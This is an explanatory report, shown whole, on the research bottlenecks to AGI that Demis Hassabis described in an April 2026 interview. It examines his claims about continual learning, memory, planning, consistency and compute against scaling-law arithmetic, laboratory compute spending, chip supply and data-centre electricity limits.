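# The research bottlenecks to AGI that Demis Hassabis named in April 2026

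## What Hassabis said in the interview

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) usually means an AI system that could match people across the whole range of mental work. Researchers disagree about where the threshold lies, how close today's systems are to it, and what stands in the way. Demis Hassabis gave his account of the obstacles on 7 April 2026 in an interview with Harry Stebbings, who hosts a podcast about technology and investment. 20VC's *DeepMind's Demis Hassabis on Why AGI is Bigger than the Industrial Revolution* (2026) introduced him as chief executive of Google DeepMind. Hassabis trained as a neuroscientist, co-founded the AI laboratory DeepMind in 2010, and shared the 2024 Nobel Prize in Chemistry for AlphaFold, a program that predicts the shapes of proteins.

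After the interview, on 5 August 2026, Google's chief executive, Sundar Pichai, and Hassabis announced in letters to staff that Hassabis would become chair of Google DeepMind and chief scientist of Alphabet, Google's parent company, while still leading the drug-discovery firm Isomorphic Labs (*The next chapter of our AI momentum*, 2026). Koray Kavukcuoglu, until then Google DeepMind's chief technology officer, took over its daily running, Nolan reported in *Demis Hassabis steps down from Google DeepMind CEO role* (2026).

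The main written records of the interview are two machine-made transcripts, one from Versolexis and one titled *Demis Hassabis*. They differ in small words but agree on the substance of what he said about bottlenecks. The Decoder's news report, *Deepmind CEO Hassabis says AGI will hit like ten industrial revolutions*, separately quotes his remarks on timing and uneven performance. This report relies on the two transcripts for the wording of his remarks on compute and of the even odds he gave on further breakthroughs.

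### Training, weights and the context window

Hassabis spoke mostly about large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as Google's Gemini. Such a model is a neural network, a very long series of simple multiplications and additions whose results depend on adjustable numbers called weights, or parameters. The weights start out random, so the output is nonsense at first.

The first stage of training, pre-training, changes that. Engineers gather an enormous body of text and cut it into tokens, which are words or fragments of words. The network takes a stretch of text as input and computes a probability for every token that might come next. A training program compares this forecast with the token that really followed, and scores the error, or loss:

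loss = −log p(next token | preceding tokens)

If the network gave the right token a probability of one half, the loss is about 0.69. If it gave it one chance in a hundred, the loss is about 4.6. For each weight, the program then works out whether a slight increase would raise or lower the loss, and moves the weight a little in the direction that lowers it:

new weight = old weight − (step size × slope of the loss for that weight)

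Training repeats this over trillions of tokens, on thousands of chips, for weeks or months. Whatever helps to predict the next token, from spelling and grammar to the capital of Peru, ends up spread across the network's weights without anyone writing it in by hand.

Post-training then turns a predictor of text into an assistant. Developers train the model further on examples of good answers and with reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts a task many times and the training program adjusts the weights to make high-scoring attempts more likely. The score may come from human ratings or an automatic check of a calculation or code. Both stages produce a foundation model, a large, broadly trained network on which developers can build other systems.

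After that, the developers fix the weights and release the model. When a user types a question, the same arithmetic runs on the new input, but no program computes a loss or updates the weights. A user who corrects a mistake on Monday and opens a new conversation on Tuesday gets a model with the same weights, and may see the same mistake again. Developers could in principle keep training a released model, but retraining is expensive, one set of weights usually serves many customers at once, and training on new material can damage older abilities. They generally release a new version, with new weights, some months later.

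Within a conversation, the model can use new information through its context window. This is the text and other input it can take into account at one time, including the user's question, earlier messages, attached documents, search results and its own answer so far. Products that seem to remember their users between conversations often save notes and put them back into the window later. In *How to Build the Future* (2026), an interview with the start-up accelerator Y Combinator at the end of April, Hassabis compared the window to human working memory. Working memory holds about seven digits, while a model's window may hold a million tokens or more. By his estimate, though, a million tokens covers only about 20 minutes of live video.

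### The exchange with Stebbings

Stebbings began by asking what AGI means. Hassabis defined it as a system that exhibits "all the cognitive capabilities the human mind has". He chose this standard because the brain is "the only existence proof we have" that general intelligence is possible.

He had spelled the definition out more fully at Davos in January. Speaking to the journalist Alex Kantrowitz, he said that "all" included the highest human creativity: devising an important conjecture as well as proving one, producing a theory on the scale of general relativity, founding a new genre of art. He added physical skill, in which he thought robots were still far behind. As Kantrowitz records in *Google DeepMind CEO Demis Hassabis on AI’s Next Breakthroughs* (2026), the interviewer objected that a system with all these abilities would count as superintelligence. Hassabis disagreed, because individual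 people have done these things. He reserved the word for abilities that no human brain has, such as thinking in 14 dimensions. The reply leaves a difficulty standing, since no individual has been Einstein, Mozart and an elite athlete at once, and his standard gathers the peaks of many people into one machine. (His "Einstein test", which 程 (2026), in *被谷歌下架的哈萨比斯，对AGI改口了*, describes, would check whether a system given only the science known before 1901 could reach Einstein's results of 1905.)

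On AGI's timing, Hassabis told Stebbings that there was "a very good chance of it being within the next five years". Asked whether his view had changed, he said not really. Around DeepMind's founding in 2010, his co-founder Shane Legg published forecasts on a blog, and the two extrapolated from growth in compute and improvements in algorithms to estimate that AGI would take roughly 20 years. "I think we're pretty much on track," he said. His public estimates have changed more than that answer suggests. In January he had told Kantrowitz that AGI was five to ten years away, and *Demis Hassabis cuts AGI timeline to two to three years* (Hunt, 2026) reports that he had shortened the forecast again by October.

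Stebbings then asked Hassabis for the biggest bottlenecks. "I think compute is the big one," Hassabis said. Compute is the amount of calculation available to a laboratory, and he gave two reasons for wanting more. The first is that larger models with more parameters are more capable, a pattern that researchers describe with fitted formulas called scaling laws. The second is that researchers need compute for experiments. "The cloud is our workbench," he said. A researcher with a new algorithmic idea has to test it at a reasonable size, because an idea that works in a small model may fail in the main one. A laboratory with many researchers and many ideas therefore needs a great deal of compute even before it trains its next product.

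Hassabis did not think the scaling laws had reached a plateau. He said the early generations of language models had brought enormous jumps, which he roughly described as almost a doubling of performance each time, and that this pace had to slow. He called the present returns "still very substantial", though somewhat smaller than at the beginning.

Stebbings asked where the field was behind expectations. Hassabis first said that it was ahead in most areas, citing video models and Genie, DeepMind's interactive world model, which generates an environment that changes in response to a user's actions. He then named continual learning as one of the "big things missing", saying that models are not very good at learning anything further after release. When Stebbings asked why, he answered that nobody had quite worked out how to integrate new learning into systems "that you spent months training",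 though all the leading laboratories were trying. He pointed to the brain, which replays the day's memories, probably during sleep, and integrates some of them into existing knowledge, a process neuroscientists call consolidation. Hassabis has long been interested in this process and wrote his doctorate on the hippocampus, a brain region central to memory.

Stebbings asked whether continual learning was the breakthrough that excited him most. Hassabis named several other areas instead of choosing one. He saw a lot of promise in new memory systems because he found it "a bit brute force" to put everything into a long context window. He also named long-term planning and hierarchical planning, which means setting subgoals first and then working out the steps within each. He said current systems are poor at planning "many years into the future", which people can do.

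Hassabis then said consistency was "maybe one of the biggest" problems. He called current systems "jagged intelligences" because they answer impressively when someone asks a question one way but "fail at quite elementary things" when the wording changes slightly. Stebbings said that, in his own experience, AI agents break down when someone moves the files they work with. Hassabis replied that a general intelligence should not have holes of that kind.

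The list follows fairly directly from his definition of AGI. He takes the human mind as the standard, so anything a person does routinely and a model does not counts as a gap, and he justified nearly every item by comparing models with brains or minds. He gave no measurements and did not say how large any of the gaps was. He also spoke as an interested party. He estimated that about 90% of the breakthroughs behind the modern AI industry came from DeepMind and two other Google research groups, and he expected laboratories that can invent new algorithms to pull ahead as the others wring "all the juice" out of the last set of ideas. Google would benefit if progress depended on both vast compute and original research. He may be right, but each claim needs support from outside the interview.

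### Adding to foundation models or replacing them

Stebbings later asked about a world after large language models and brought up Yann LeCun, a pioneer of neural networks. In January, Hassabis had described LeCun as believing that large foundation models are a kind of dead end. Hassabis disagrees. He expects the models to remain, with anything new "built on top of these foundation models". He told Stebbings that the only open question was whether such a model would be "the key component only" of a future AGI or the total system.

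Hassabis cited AlphaGo, an earlier DeepMind program, to Kantrowitz as an example of a hybrid system. AlphaGo, which beat a world champion at the board game Go, combined neural networks with Monte Carlo tree search, a procedure that explores possible sequences of moves and concentrates on the promising ones. A separate memory, or a planner that calls on a world model, would be added to a language model in the same sense, and the language model would still handle much of the task.

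He then put the chance that "some things" were still missing and would require breakthroughs at 50/50, and suggested that world models might be among them. Taken literally, this clashes with his earlier list of missing things, which he gave without any such doubt. His answer to Y Combinator three weeks later mostly resolves the conflict. There he called continual learning, long-term reasoning and some aspects of memory unsolved, added consistency, and said that AGI would require all of them. He put the odds at about 50-50 between existing techniques scaling up to these abilities with incremental innovation and "one or two big ideas" remaining to be found. He was therefore in no doubt that the abilities were lacking; the odds concern how to achieve them, and both possibilities assume continued research.

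### His other lists from early 2026

Hassabis gave similar lists in other interviews between January and late April 2026, which are easy to confuse with this podcast. In the conversation with Stebbings, he did not list reasoning as a separate gap. He first mentioned world models as a field that had exceeded his expectations, and only later as a possible missing piece. He particularly stressed consistency, and he gave even odds that further breakthroughs would be needed. Energy, often cited as a limit on AI, came up because Stebbings asked about it, and Hassabis answered that AI would eventually more than pay for its energy costs.

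The lists overlap all the same. The table sets the April podcast beside the interviews that came before and after it.

| | Davos, January 2026 | Podcast, 7 April | Y Combinator, 29 April |
|---|---|---|---|
| Continual learning | Listed | Listed | Listed |
| Memory | Better memory; longer or more efficient context windows | New memory systems | "Some aspects of memory" |
| Planning and reasoning | Long-term reasoning and planning | Long-term and hierarchical planning | Long-term reasoning |
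| Consistency | Not in the list | "Maybe one of the biggest" | Listed |
| World models | Essential for planning, but outside the list | A possible missing piece | Not in the list |
| Are big new ideas necessary? | Probably, one or two | 50/50 | About 50-50, one or two at most |
| AGI | Five to ten years away | "Very good chance" within five years | Around 2030 |

Hassabis names continual learning and memory every time. He also always includes some ability to sustain a line of thought or action over a long period, which he calls planning on one occasion and reasoning on another. The two words refer to different failures. In the Y Combinator interview, he described watching Gemini play chess. It would consider a move, recognise it as a blunder, find nothing better and play it anyway. That lapse occurred within a few minutes of reasoning, whereas his example of planning at Davos was a student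 who spends four years on a degree to get a better job in ten.

World models are harder to classify, because Hassabis left them off his lists of missing abilities but brought them up when discussing possible breakthroughs. At Davos he called them essential for AGI, because a system that can predict how the physical world behaves could use those predictions to plan. On that account, a world model is a means to better planning, which may explain both the omission and the mention.

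Hassabis did not include consistency in his January list, but he had already raised it in December 2025. In a Google DeepMind podcast that month, which Versolexis also transcribed, he contrasted gold-medal results at the International Mathematical Olympiad with trivial slips in logic, and said that something was "missing still from these systems in terms of their consistency". He also used the phrase "jagged intelligences", which he credited to other people.

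His view of the remedy shifted slightly between Davos and April. At Davos, he was pressed to choose between scaling up existing ideas and finding one or two major innovations, and said he would probably be in the camp that expects the innovations. In April he said the two were equally likely.

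## Compute for scaling and for experiments

Hassabis put compute first on his list because laboratories need it both to train bigger models and to test new ideas. Training a bigger model takes one enormous run, which produces the system that a laboratory releases, while testing new ideas takes many smaller runs, most of which customers never see. Researchers understand the large runs better because they have had formulas since 2020 for how a model's error falls as the model grows.

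### What a larger training run buys

In 2022, Jordan Hoffmann and colleagues at DeepMind trained more than 400 language models of different sizes on different amounts of text. They then fitted a formula to the results:

L = E + A/N^a + B/D^b

L is the loss on text the model has not seen, N is the number of parameters, and D is the number of tokens in the training text. E is the loss that even a perfect model would have, since nobody can predict every next word. The other two terms make up the reducible error. A/N^a is the penalty for too small a model, and B/D^b is the penalty for training it on too little text.

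Hoffmann's team estimated a at 0.34 and b at 0.28. They used their results to build Chinchilla, a 70-billion-parameter model trained on 1.4 trillion tokens. It beat Gopher, an earlier DeepMind model with four times as many parameters, which was trained with about as much compute but on only about a fifth as much text. Until then, developers had used too much of their compute to make models larger rather than to train them on more text.

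In 2024, Tamay Besiroglu and colleagues at Epoch AI, a research group that gathers data on AI, found that the fit was faulty. They recovered most of the original data points from a graph in the paper, and the published numbers matched those points poorly. Their new fit gave E = 1.82, A = 482, B = 2,085, a = 0.35 and b = 0.37. Because the exponents a and b are so close, a developer with more compute should increase the size of the model and the amount of text in roughly equal proportion. This agrees with the results of two other methods in the 2022 paper.

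The formula shows what tenfold compute buys. Training takes about six operations per parameter per token, so C ≈ 6ND. For a fixed C, a developer can trade size against text until a little more of either would reduce the loss equally. At that best balance,

reducible error ∝ C^(−ab/(a + b))

The exponent is about 0.15 with the original values and 0.18 with the corrected ones. Ten times as much compute therefore multiplies the reducible error by about 0.70 or 0.66, cutting it by 30% to 34%.

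Each tenfold increase in compute reduces the error by less than the one before. On the corrected fit, Chinchilla had a reducible error of about 0.157 on top of the fixed 1.82. Ten times the compute would bring that down to 0.104, a hundred times to 0.069, and a thousand times to 0.046. The first tenfold increase removes 0.053, while the third removes only 0.023 and takes a hundred times as much additional compute. Halving the reducible error takes about 50 times the compute, or about 90 times on the original fit. Epoch AI estimates that the compute used to train leading language models has grown about fivefold a year since 2020, which would be enough to halve the reducible error about every two and a half years.

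Hassabis's account of the returns agrees with this arithmetic, since the formula also predicts gains that shrink from the start but never stop. But the formula only predicts how well a model forecasts text. A small drop in loss may come with a useful new ability or with nothing that a user would notice. The formula also leaves out reinforcement learning and the computation a model does while answering, both of which now take a good deal of compute. Developers also often depart from the recommended balance by training a smaller model on much more text, because it will be cheaper to run.

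Evidence on actual returns to scaling in 2026 is harder to interpret, because laboratories change their methods and their scale at the same time. Progress also does not always come from larger training runs. Epoch AI concluded that GPT-5, which OpenAI released in August 2025, used less compute in its final training run than its predecessor, GPT-4.5. OpenAI had found more to gain in post-training, and it probably did not want to fall behind competitors by taking the time to scale that up to a run of GPT-4.5's size. Epoch AI expected the next flagship model to use a larger run again. OpenAI's total spending on research compute meanwhile rose from about $5 billion in 2024 to a projected $9 billion in 2025, so the company needed more compute even in the year when its main run shrank.

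Epoch AI found that Anthropic, the maker of the Claude models, spent over ten times as much on compute in a year as the Chinese companies MiniMax and Zhipu AI (now Z.ai) combined. In October 2026, Zhipu's GLM-5.3 was the best model with downloadable weights on a set of hacking tests in Epoch AI's *Data Insights*, matching the scores of the leading closed models from six or seven months earlier. A tenfold advantage in spending thus goes with a lead of about half a year, at least in that one field. The comparison probably understates the value of compute, since a follower can copy what the leaders have already paid to discover.

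Companies' spending on compute also supports Hassabis's claim that returns from scaling are smaller but still substantial. *Anthropic's compute spending is increasing by 4x per year* puts that company's compute and infrastructure bill at nearly $10 billion for the third quarter of 2026, against $433 million for all of 2023. Executives would probably not have approved such sums if they believed that returns had stopped. Much of the money pays for serving customers, though, and companies can all make the same mistake. Hassabis's claim fits all the evidence above, but nobody outside the laboratories can say how much of the recent progress came from scale alone.

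### Why a small test can mislead

Hassabis's second reason depends on new ideas working differently in small and large models, even though both run the same kind of program on the same kind of text.

One cause is that the ranking of two methods can change with scale. Suppose that the reducible error of an established method falls as C^−0.15, where C is compute in multiples of a very small first test. A new method's error starts 30% higher but falls faster, as 1.3 × C^−0.18. At a hundred times the first test's compute, its error is still 13% higher, and a sensible researcher would drop it. The two curves cross at about 6,300 times, and at a million times the new method's error is 14% lower. An early advantage can also disappear in the main run, for example when a trick helps a small model learn something that a large model would have learned anyway.

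Training data can cause a similar surprise. By the Chinchilla rule, a test with 1% of the full run's compute uses about a tenth of the parameters and a tenth of the text. A laboratory might test a strict filter that keeps only the best tenth of its documents. If those documents are just enough for the test to use each one once, the filter looks excellent. The full run needs ten times as much text, so it has to go through the same documents ten times, and the model learns less from each pass.

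The best training settings also change with model size. The best step size for updating the weights in a small network may be too large for a big one, and can make its loss jump partway through training. A researcher who carefully tunes a new method on a small model and uses the same settings on a larger one may see it fail for reasons unrelated to the idea.

Reinforcement learning also has a threshold, because the training program can only reward attempts that succeed. If a small model solves a hard programming task once in 10,000 tries and the program samples 64 attempts, the chance that at least one succeeds is about 0.6%, and the model learns almost nothing. A larger model that solves the task once in 20 tries has a 96% chance of at least one success. A method that seems useless on the small model might therefore work well on the larger one.

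Researchers can partly solve this problem by running a new method at several increasing sizes, fitting a curve to the results and extrapolating it. This is much safer than trusting one small test, and it is one of the main practical uses of scaling laws. However, it requires several runs per idea, and the largest has to be reasonably close to full scale.

### How laboratories divide their compute

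Companies seldom publish what they spend on experiments. Denain and Wu (2026), in *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending*, estimated it for MiniMax, Z.ai and OpenAI. They compared each company's total spending on research and development (R&D) compute with the likely cost of its final training runs, which produced the released models. MiniMax and Z.ai had disclosed their totals when they listed their shares in Hong Kong in January 2026. For OpenAI, Denain and Wu used an earlier Epoch AI estimate.

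| Company | Spending period | R&D compute | Share spent on final runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 2024 | $5 billion | 9.6% |
| Z.ai | July 2024 to June 2025 | $216 million | 12.3% |
| MiniMax | October 2024 to September 2025 | $141 million | 22.6% |

OpenAI spent more than nine dollars on other R&D compute for every dollar it spent on final training runs. That other work includes experiments at various sizes, basic research, generating synthetic training data, and models the company never releases, so not all of it is the compute for experiments that Hassabis described. The shares are rough because Denain and Wu had to assume prices and efficiencies. MiniMax's figure also depends heavily on a guess about one video model, and without that model's family, MiniMax's share falls to about 12%. Experiments leave chips idle more often than final runs do, because jobs crash and researchers stop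 to fix errors, so they account for a smaller share of the computation than of the spending.

Denain and Wu expected companies trailing the frontier to spend relatively less on exploration, since they can learn from the leaders which ideas work. MiniMax fits that expectation but Z.ai does not, and Denain and Wu drew no firm conclusion from three companies.

The rest of a laboratory's compute goes to serving users. OpenAI spent $1.8 billion on this in 2024, according to press reports that Epoch AI collected. When that is added to the R&D figure, final runs took about 7% of OpenAI's compute spending, serving took 26%, and experiments and other development took the remaining two-thirds. As ChatGPT grew, serving took a larger share, and by 2025 OpenAI divided its compute about evenly between R&D and serving, according to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026). Anthropic devoted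 a larger share to R&D. Downing (2026) reported in *Anthropic's IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D* that the company's compute bill for the first half of 2026 was $8.9 billion, of which less than a third went on serving customers.

A worked example shows how experiments come to outweigh the run they prepare for. Denain and Wu convert operations into dollars in this way:

cost = operations ÷ (chip's peak speed × share of that speed in use × 3,600) × price per chip-hour

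Grok 4, a model that Elon Musk's company xAI released in 2025, took about 5 × 10^26 operations by Epoch AI's estimate. A chip of the type that Denain and Wu assume can do almost 10^15 operations a second. At 30% of that speed and $2 an hour, the run needs about 470 million chip-hours and costs roughly $940 million. (Their full ranges for speed and price would give anything from $600 million to $2.8 billion.)

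A test that uses 1% of a final run's compute costs about $9 million. A thousand such tests, which is not many for a laboratory with hundreds of researchers, cost a little over $9 billion, as much as ten final runs. OpenAI was projected to spend about that much on all its R&D compute in 2025.

No laboratory would test every idea at that size. It could test 1,000 ideas at 0.1% of a final run, the best 100 at 1%, and the best five at 10%. The three rounds would use as much compute as two and a half final runs, instead of ten. But the first round would eliminate every method that only does better at larger scale, like the slow starter in the earlier example. More compute lets a laboratory keep testing such ideas for longer, which is the best argument for Hassabis's view that the supply of compute limits the supply of new algorithms.

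### Spending and chip supply in late 2026

Google first responded to the problem by merging its two main AI research groups, Google Brain and DeepMind, under Hassabis in 2023. The merger was necessary to pool the compute for training Gemini, according to *Google’s Nobel-winning AI leader sees a ‘renaissance’ ahead* (Lichtenberg, 2026). In the Versolexis transcript, Hassabis says that the company could then build the biggest models "rather than having two or three versions". By the scaling formula, each of three teams with a third of the compute would end up with a reducible error about 20% higher than one team with all of it. A laboratory can pool its compute only once, and after that it can grow only by getting more chips.

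The big technology companies are spending so much that it strains their finances. In April, Axios' *AI's compute wars* (2026) reported that the largest cloud companies were expected to make nearly $700 billion in capital investments that year. Alphabet's capital spending in the third quarter was $51.4 billion, or 121% of the cash its business brought in (Rijo, 2026, *Alphabet's free cash flow drops to negative $9.1bn despite $26.2bn profit*). It sold $41.1 billion of shares and notes, and would have to spend another $63 billion to $73 billion in the fourth quarter to meet its plan for the year. Its commitments, some of which run past 2031, came to $1.08 trillion (Rijo, 2026, *Google ad clicks gain 8% in Q3*).

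Laboratories without a rich parent company are short enough of compute to pay extra for getting it quickly. Anthropic's compute and infrastructure costs reached $9.9 billion in the third quarter, more than in the previous six months combined. That was 58% of its revenue, up from 48% a quarter earlier, and $5 billion of it went on short-term contracts (TMTPost, *Anthropic第三季度算力及基础设施支出达99亿美元，占营收58%*, 2026). The company told investors that compute costs significantly more under these contracts than under its long-term deals, and mainly blamed them for an operating loss of $567 million. Anthropic has also committed to about $895.4 billion of future spending, most of it for compute and infrastructure (Nolan, *Anthropic’s growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter*, 2026), and plans to set up its own data centres (Forlini, *Anthropic plans to spend up to $567 billion on compute*, 2026).

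Epoch AI notes that SpaceX, which now owns xAI, leases some of its data-centre capacity to both Anthropic and Google. Google rents this capacity even though Google DeepMind already had a lot of computing power. Epoch AI estimated that at the end of 2025 Google DeepMind had the use of computing power equal to about 1.6 million H100s, the Nvidia chip from 2022 that researchers use as a unit. OpenAI had about 1.7 million and Anthropic 1.2 million. The range for Google DeepMind runs from 1 million to 2.5 million, because outsiders cannot see how Google divides its machines between the laboratory, its other products and cloud customers.

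More money alone cannot quickly relieve the shortage, because only a few companies can make the parts. TSMC in Taiwan produces nearly all advanced AI chips. Samsung, SK Hynix and Micron make almost all of the high-bandwidth memory, the fast memory that feeds data to the processor. The Dutch company ASML is the only maker of the most advanced machines for etching circuits. Epoch AI's *What you need to know about AI chips* (2026) describes memory as perhaps the tightest constraint in late 2025. Epoch AI found that four chip designers (Nvidia, Google, AMD and Amazon) bought over 90% of the world's high-bandwidth memory by value in 2025, and a similar share of the capacity for packaging, the step that joins memory and processor. By May 2026, memory had risen to 63% of the component cost of an AI chip, according to Epoch AI's *The finances of AI*.

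The Center for a New American Security, a Washington research institute, concluded in *American AI Companies Can't Get Enough Chips* (2026) that chip production had become a binding constraint on the expansion in 2026 because new factories take years to build. In August, Epoch AI's *Will financing bottleneck AI compute?* (2026) examined Anthropic's plans and judged that a lack of capital was unlikely to be the immediate obstacle. Alphabet's third quarter suggests that this could change. Electricity is another limit.

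Even so, the computing power of the AI chips sold each quarter has grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024, by Epoch AI's count, after growing roughly sixfold in 2023. In the third quarter of 2026, the chip company Broadcom shipped Google-designed processors with the combined computing power of 2 million H100s. That was more than Epoch AI's central estimate of all the computing power Google DeepMind was using nine months earlier.

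The leading laboratories' computing power has grown faster still. OpenAI's roughly quadrupled in 2024 and again in 2025. The laboratories can outpace the market only by taking a larger share of it, which they can still do because most of the world's AI compute probably goes to other users. Once they can't increase their share, their compute can grow only as fast as chip production does. Epoch AI points out that capital spending on AI is already approaching $1 trillion a year, so a large acceleration in production would require dramatic changes in the economy. If Hassabis is right that progress depends on compute, progress would slow once the laboratories reached that limit, unless better algorithms made up the difference.

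### Why cheaper models do not end the shortage

Better algorithms are already making AI cheaper quickly. Roodman and Bye (2026), in *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology*, calculated that the lowest cost of reaching a given score on five tests of mathematics, science and games fell by about 47% a quarter, or 13-fold a year. In January 2025, OpenAI's o3 could score 75% on a set of PhD-level science questions for about 30 cents a question. Less than 18 months later, the company's GPT-5.6 Luna matched that score for 0.04 cents a question.

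Prices fall fastest when a score is new. The decline starts at about 66% a quarter and slows to 32% after two years, perhaps because companies can briefly charge a premium for an ability no one else offers. *The Price of Progress* (2025) found that prices fell five- to tenfold a year, and cites earlier work in which the yearly fall ranged from about threefold to a thousandfold, depending on the test and the level of performance. Prices are also an imperfect guide to costs when investors cover some companies' losses. Still, all these estimates show a steep decline, and hardware explains only a small part of it. Epoch AI estimates that AI chips deliver about 49% more performance per dollar each year. If prices fall 13-fold a year, a factor of almost nine must come from better models and software and thinner profit margins.

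At first sight, this seems to weaken Hassabis's case. If the same result takes a thirteenth of the compute a year later, a laboratory could apparently keep its current chips and wait.

Axios reported that AI usage has grown faster than costs have fallen, so total spending has kept rising. Economists call this the Jevons paradox, after William Stanley Jevons, who observed in 1865 that more efficient steam engines had increased Britain's consumption of coal. In Anthropic's accounts, for example, price cuts and discounts reduced revenue by about $600 million between the second and third quarters of 2026, but revenue still rose by $5.4 billion because people used the models much more. Lower prices make it worth using AI for tasks that were too expensive a year ago, and an agent that works for hours uses far more computation than a chatbot that answers one question.

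The 13-fold figure also describes a fixed level of performance, while the laboratories compete to reach the highest level. A company that discovers a method twice as efficient can halve its training bill or train a better model for the same money. Training runs have grown fivefold a year, which shows that the leaders have usually chosen the better model. Customers and investors compare the companies on current performance, so the companies have little reason to settle for last year's level to save compute.

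Research is under the most pressure, because the compute a useful experiment needs depends on the size of the training run it is meant to inform. If final runs grow fivefold in a year, a test that uses 1% of a final run's compute also grows fivefold. With chips that provide 49% more compute per dollar, the test's cost still rises a little more than threefold. Laboratories are also running more tests as they hire more researchers and give them AI agents that can write and launch their own experiments.

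## Electricity as a limit on compute

Electricity can delay a laboratory's use of the chips it has bought, because a power connection can take longer to get than the chips or the building. Hassabis did not list electricity among the bottlenecks.

### How much electricity data centres use

Engineers usually describe a data centre by its power, the rate at which it draws electricity. A site that draws one gigawatt (GW) all year uses

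1 GW × 8,760 hours = 8,760 gigawatt-hours = 8.76 terawatt-hours (TWh)

Renewable sources generated 153 TWh of electricity in Britain in 2025, or 52.1% of the country's total, according to Xinhua's *Britain looks to AI to advance clean energy transition* (2026). The total was therefore about 294 TWh. A one-gigawatt data centre running at full power all year would use 3% of that.

The International Energy Agency (IEA) estimates in *The AI and energy nexus continues to evolve rapidly* that the world's data centres used 485 TWh of electricity in 2025, as much as 55 one-gigawatt sites running all year. Their consumption rose by 17% that year, and that of AI-focused centres by 50%. The IEA expects the total to reach 950 TWh in 2030, about 3% of the world's electricity. Its forecast a year earlier was 945 TWh, which The Star's *AI surge to double data centre electricity demand by 2030* (2025) described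 as slightly more than Japan's total consumption.

The IEA found that the energy used per AI task has fallen at least tenfold a year, and that answering every conventional internet search with a simple AI text query would use less than 4 TWh a year. But video generation, long reasoning and agents can use hundreds or thousands of times as much energy per request, and people are using them more.

The world as a whole can generate enough electricity for this growth. The IEA's *Global electricity demand growth accelerates as markets navigate energy price shocks* forecasts that global consumption will rise from 28,600 TWh in 2025 to 30,700 TWh in 2027, about 1,050 TWh a year. The agency expects data centres to add a little over 90 TWh a year, less than a tenth of the increase.

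Data centres are hard to supply with electricity because they concentrate their demand in a few places and their developers want power quickly. *Key questions on energy and AI*, a presentation for the IEA (Kauf, 2026), reports that companies are building 21 large AI data centres in the United States, all but two of them no more than 65 km from a city with 100,000 or more inhabitants. The 140 data centres proposed for Britain could need 50 GW, which the engineering institution IET puts at 5 GW more than the country's peak demand.

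### Why the connection takes longer than the building

Electricity reaches a data centre over high-voltage lines and through a substation, where transformers lower the voltage and circuit breakers cut the current if something fails. When a developer asks for a connection, the grid company studies whether its system could carry the extra load in the most strained hour of the year. If it could not, the developer has to wait for new lines, substations or power stations to be built.

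| | Time needed |
|---|---|
| Data centre | 2 to 3 years |
| Transformer | 2 to 5 years |
| High-voltage circuit breaker | 3 to 5½ years |
| Gas turbine | About 5 years |
| Grid connection | Up to 7 to 10 years at some US utilities |

The building time comes from the IEA's *Energy demand from AI*. *Rethinking Load Growth*, a Duke University study by Norris, Profeta and colleagues (2025), collects the American figures for transformers, breakers and connections, which are mostly from 2024. In 2020, a transformer took less than a year to arrive.

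Gas turbines are scarce because manufacturers cut back when demand was weak. Wood Mackenzie's *Supply chain bottlenecks threaten US data centre power ambitions* estimates that about 10 GW of turbines a year reach the United States, while 14 utilities there have committed to 64 GW of new capacity. At that rate, manufacturers would need more than six years to supply those utilities alone. One manufacturer, Siemens Energy, is converting a turbine factory to make large transformers, which are even scarcer.

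Queues for grid connections overstate real demand because developers often apply in several places and build in one. In Texas, large users, mostly data centres, had asked to connect about 63 GW by December 2024 and over 230 GW by January 2026, although the state's record peak demand is 85 GW. Speculative applications delay serious ones by taking up the grid company's time. In *Energy and AI* (2025), the IEA estimated that grid constraints could delay about 20% of the data-centre capacity planned for construction by 2030.

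xAI ran into this mismatch in Memphis, Tennessee. It installed 100,000 H100 chips in a former appliance factory in 122 days and began training there in July 2024. The site needed about 150 megawatts, or 1.3 TWh over a full year, but the local grid could at first supply only a small part of that. The Tennessee Valley Authority, the regional power company, approved the full 150 megawatts in November 2024, and the new substation began operating in May 2025, ten months after training began. In the meantime, xAI relied on gas turbines brought in by trailer, over the objections of residents worried about air pollution.

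The Memphis site needed about 1.5 kilowatts for each chip, including cooling. Epoch AI estimated that Google DeepMind's computing power at the end of 2025 was equivalent to about 1.6 million H100s, which would draw 2.4 gigawatts at that rate. The true figure is probably lower, since newer chips do the same calculations with less power.

Other developers have copied xAI's solution. Kauf counts 47 GW of on-site gas projects for American data centres, under development or proposed. The IEA found from satellite images that developers had begun clearing land or building at only about a fifth of these projects. It expects 15 to 27 GW of on-site gas to power data centres by 2030. The IEA calculates that developers must install 30% to 70% more generating capacity than the data centre needs, to cover breakdowns and swings in the chips' demand that can exceed half of the site's capacity within a second.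 They also have to join the same queue for turbines as the utilities.

Electricity has so far delayed the growth of compute more than it has capped it. A company with enough money can build where power is available, or generate its own at a higher price. But a two-year delay is serious for a laboratory whose rivals multiply their compute several times in that period.

### Hassabis's estimate for national grids

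Hassabis expected AI eventually to "more than pay for itself" in energy through climate and weather models, new technologies such as fusion, and better use of existing infrastructure. He gave a number only for infrastructure, estimating in the Versolexis transcript that national grids could yield "30-40% more efficiency". He did not explain what he meant by efficiency.

Engineers usually define a grid's efficiency as the share of the electricity entering it that reaches customers. The rest heats wires and transformers. American grids lose about 5%, and British grids about 8%, which is close to the world average. If Britain eliminated every loss, which no software could do, its customers would get about 9% more electricity from the same power stations. The estimated gain of 30% to 40% is therefore impossible in this sense of efficiency.

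It is more plausible as a claim about unused capacity. Companies build a grid for the few hours of highest demand, during a heatwave or a cold snap, and much of it stands idle the rest of the time. The usual measure is the load factor:

load factor = average demand ÷ peak demand

American power systems have an average load factor of 53%, ranging from 43% to 61%, according to a presentation of the Duke study by Norris (2025), also titled *Rethinking Load Growth*. Delivering 30% to 40% more electricity without raising the peak would increase the average load factor to between 69% and 74%, which is well above current practice but physically possible.

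Norris and colleagues calculated how much new demand could fit into this idle capacity if the new users cut their consumption when demand was highest. They took the hourly demand of 22 grid regions, which serve 95% of American peak load, and added the same amount of new load to every hour. In any hour when the total exceeded the peak that planners already prepare for, they reduced the new load by the excess. They then increased the new load until the cuts over a year reached a chosen share of what it would have consumed without them.

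| Share of new users' consumption cut | New load that fits | Average length of a cut | Extra electricity delivered |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25% | 76 GW | 1.7 hours | About 19% |
| 0.5% | 98 GW | 2.1 hours | About 24% |
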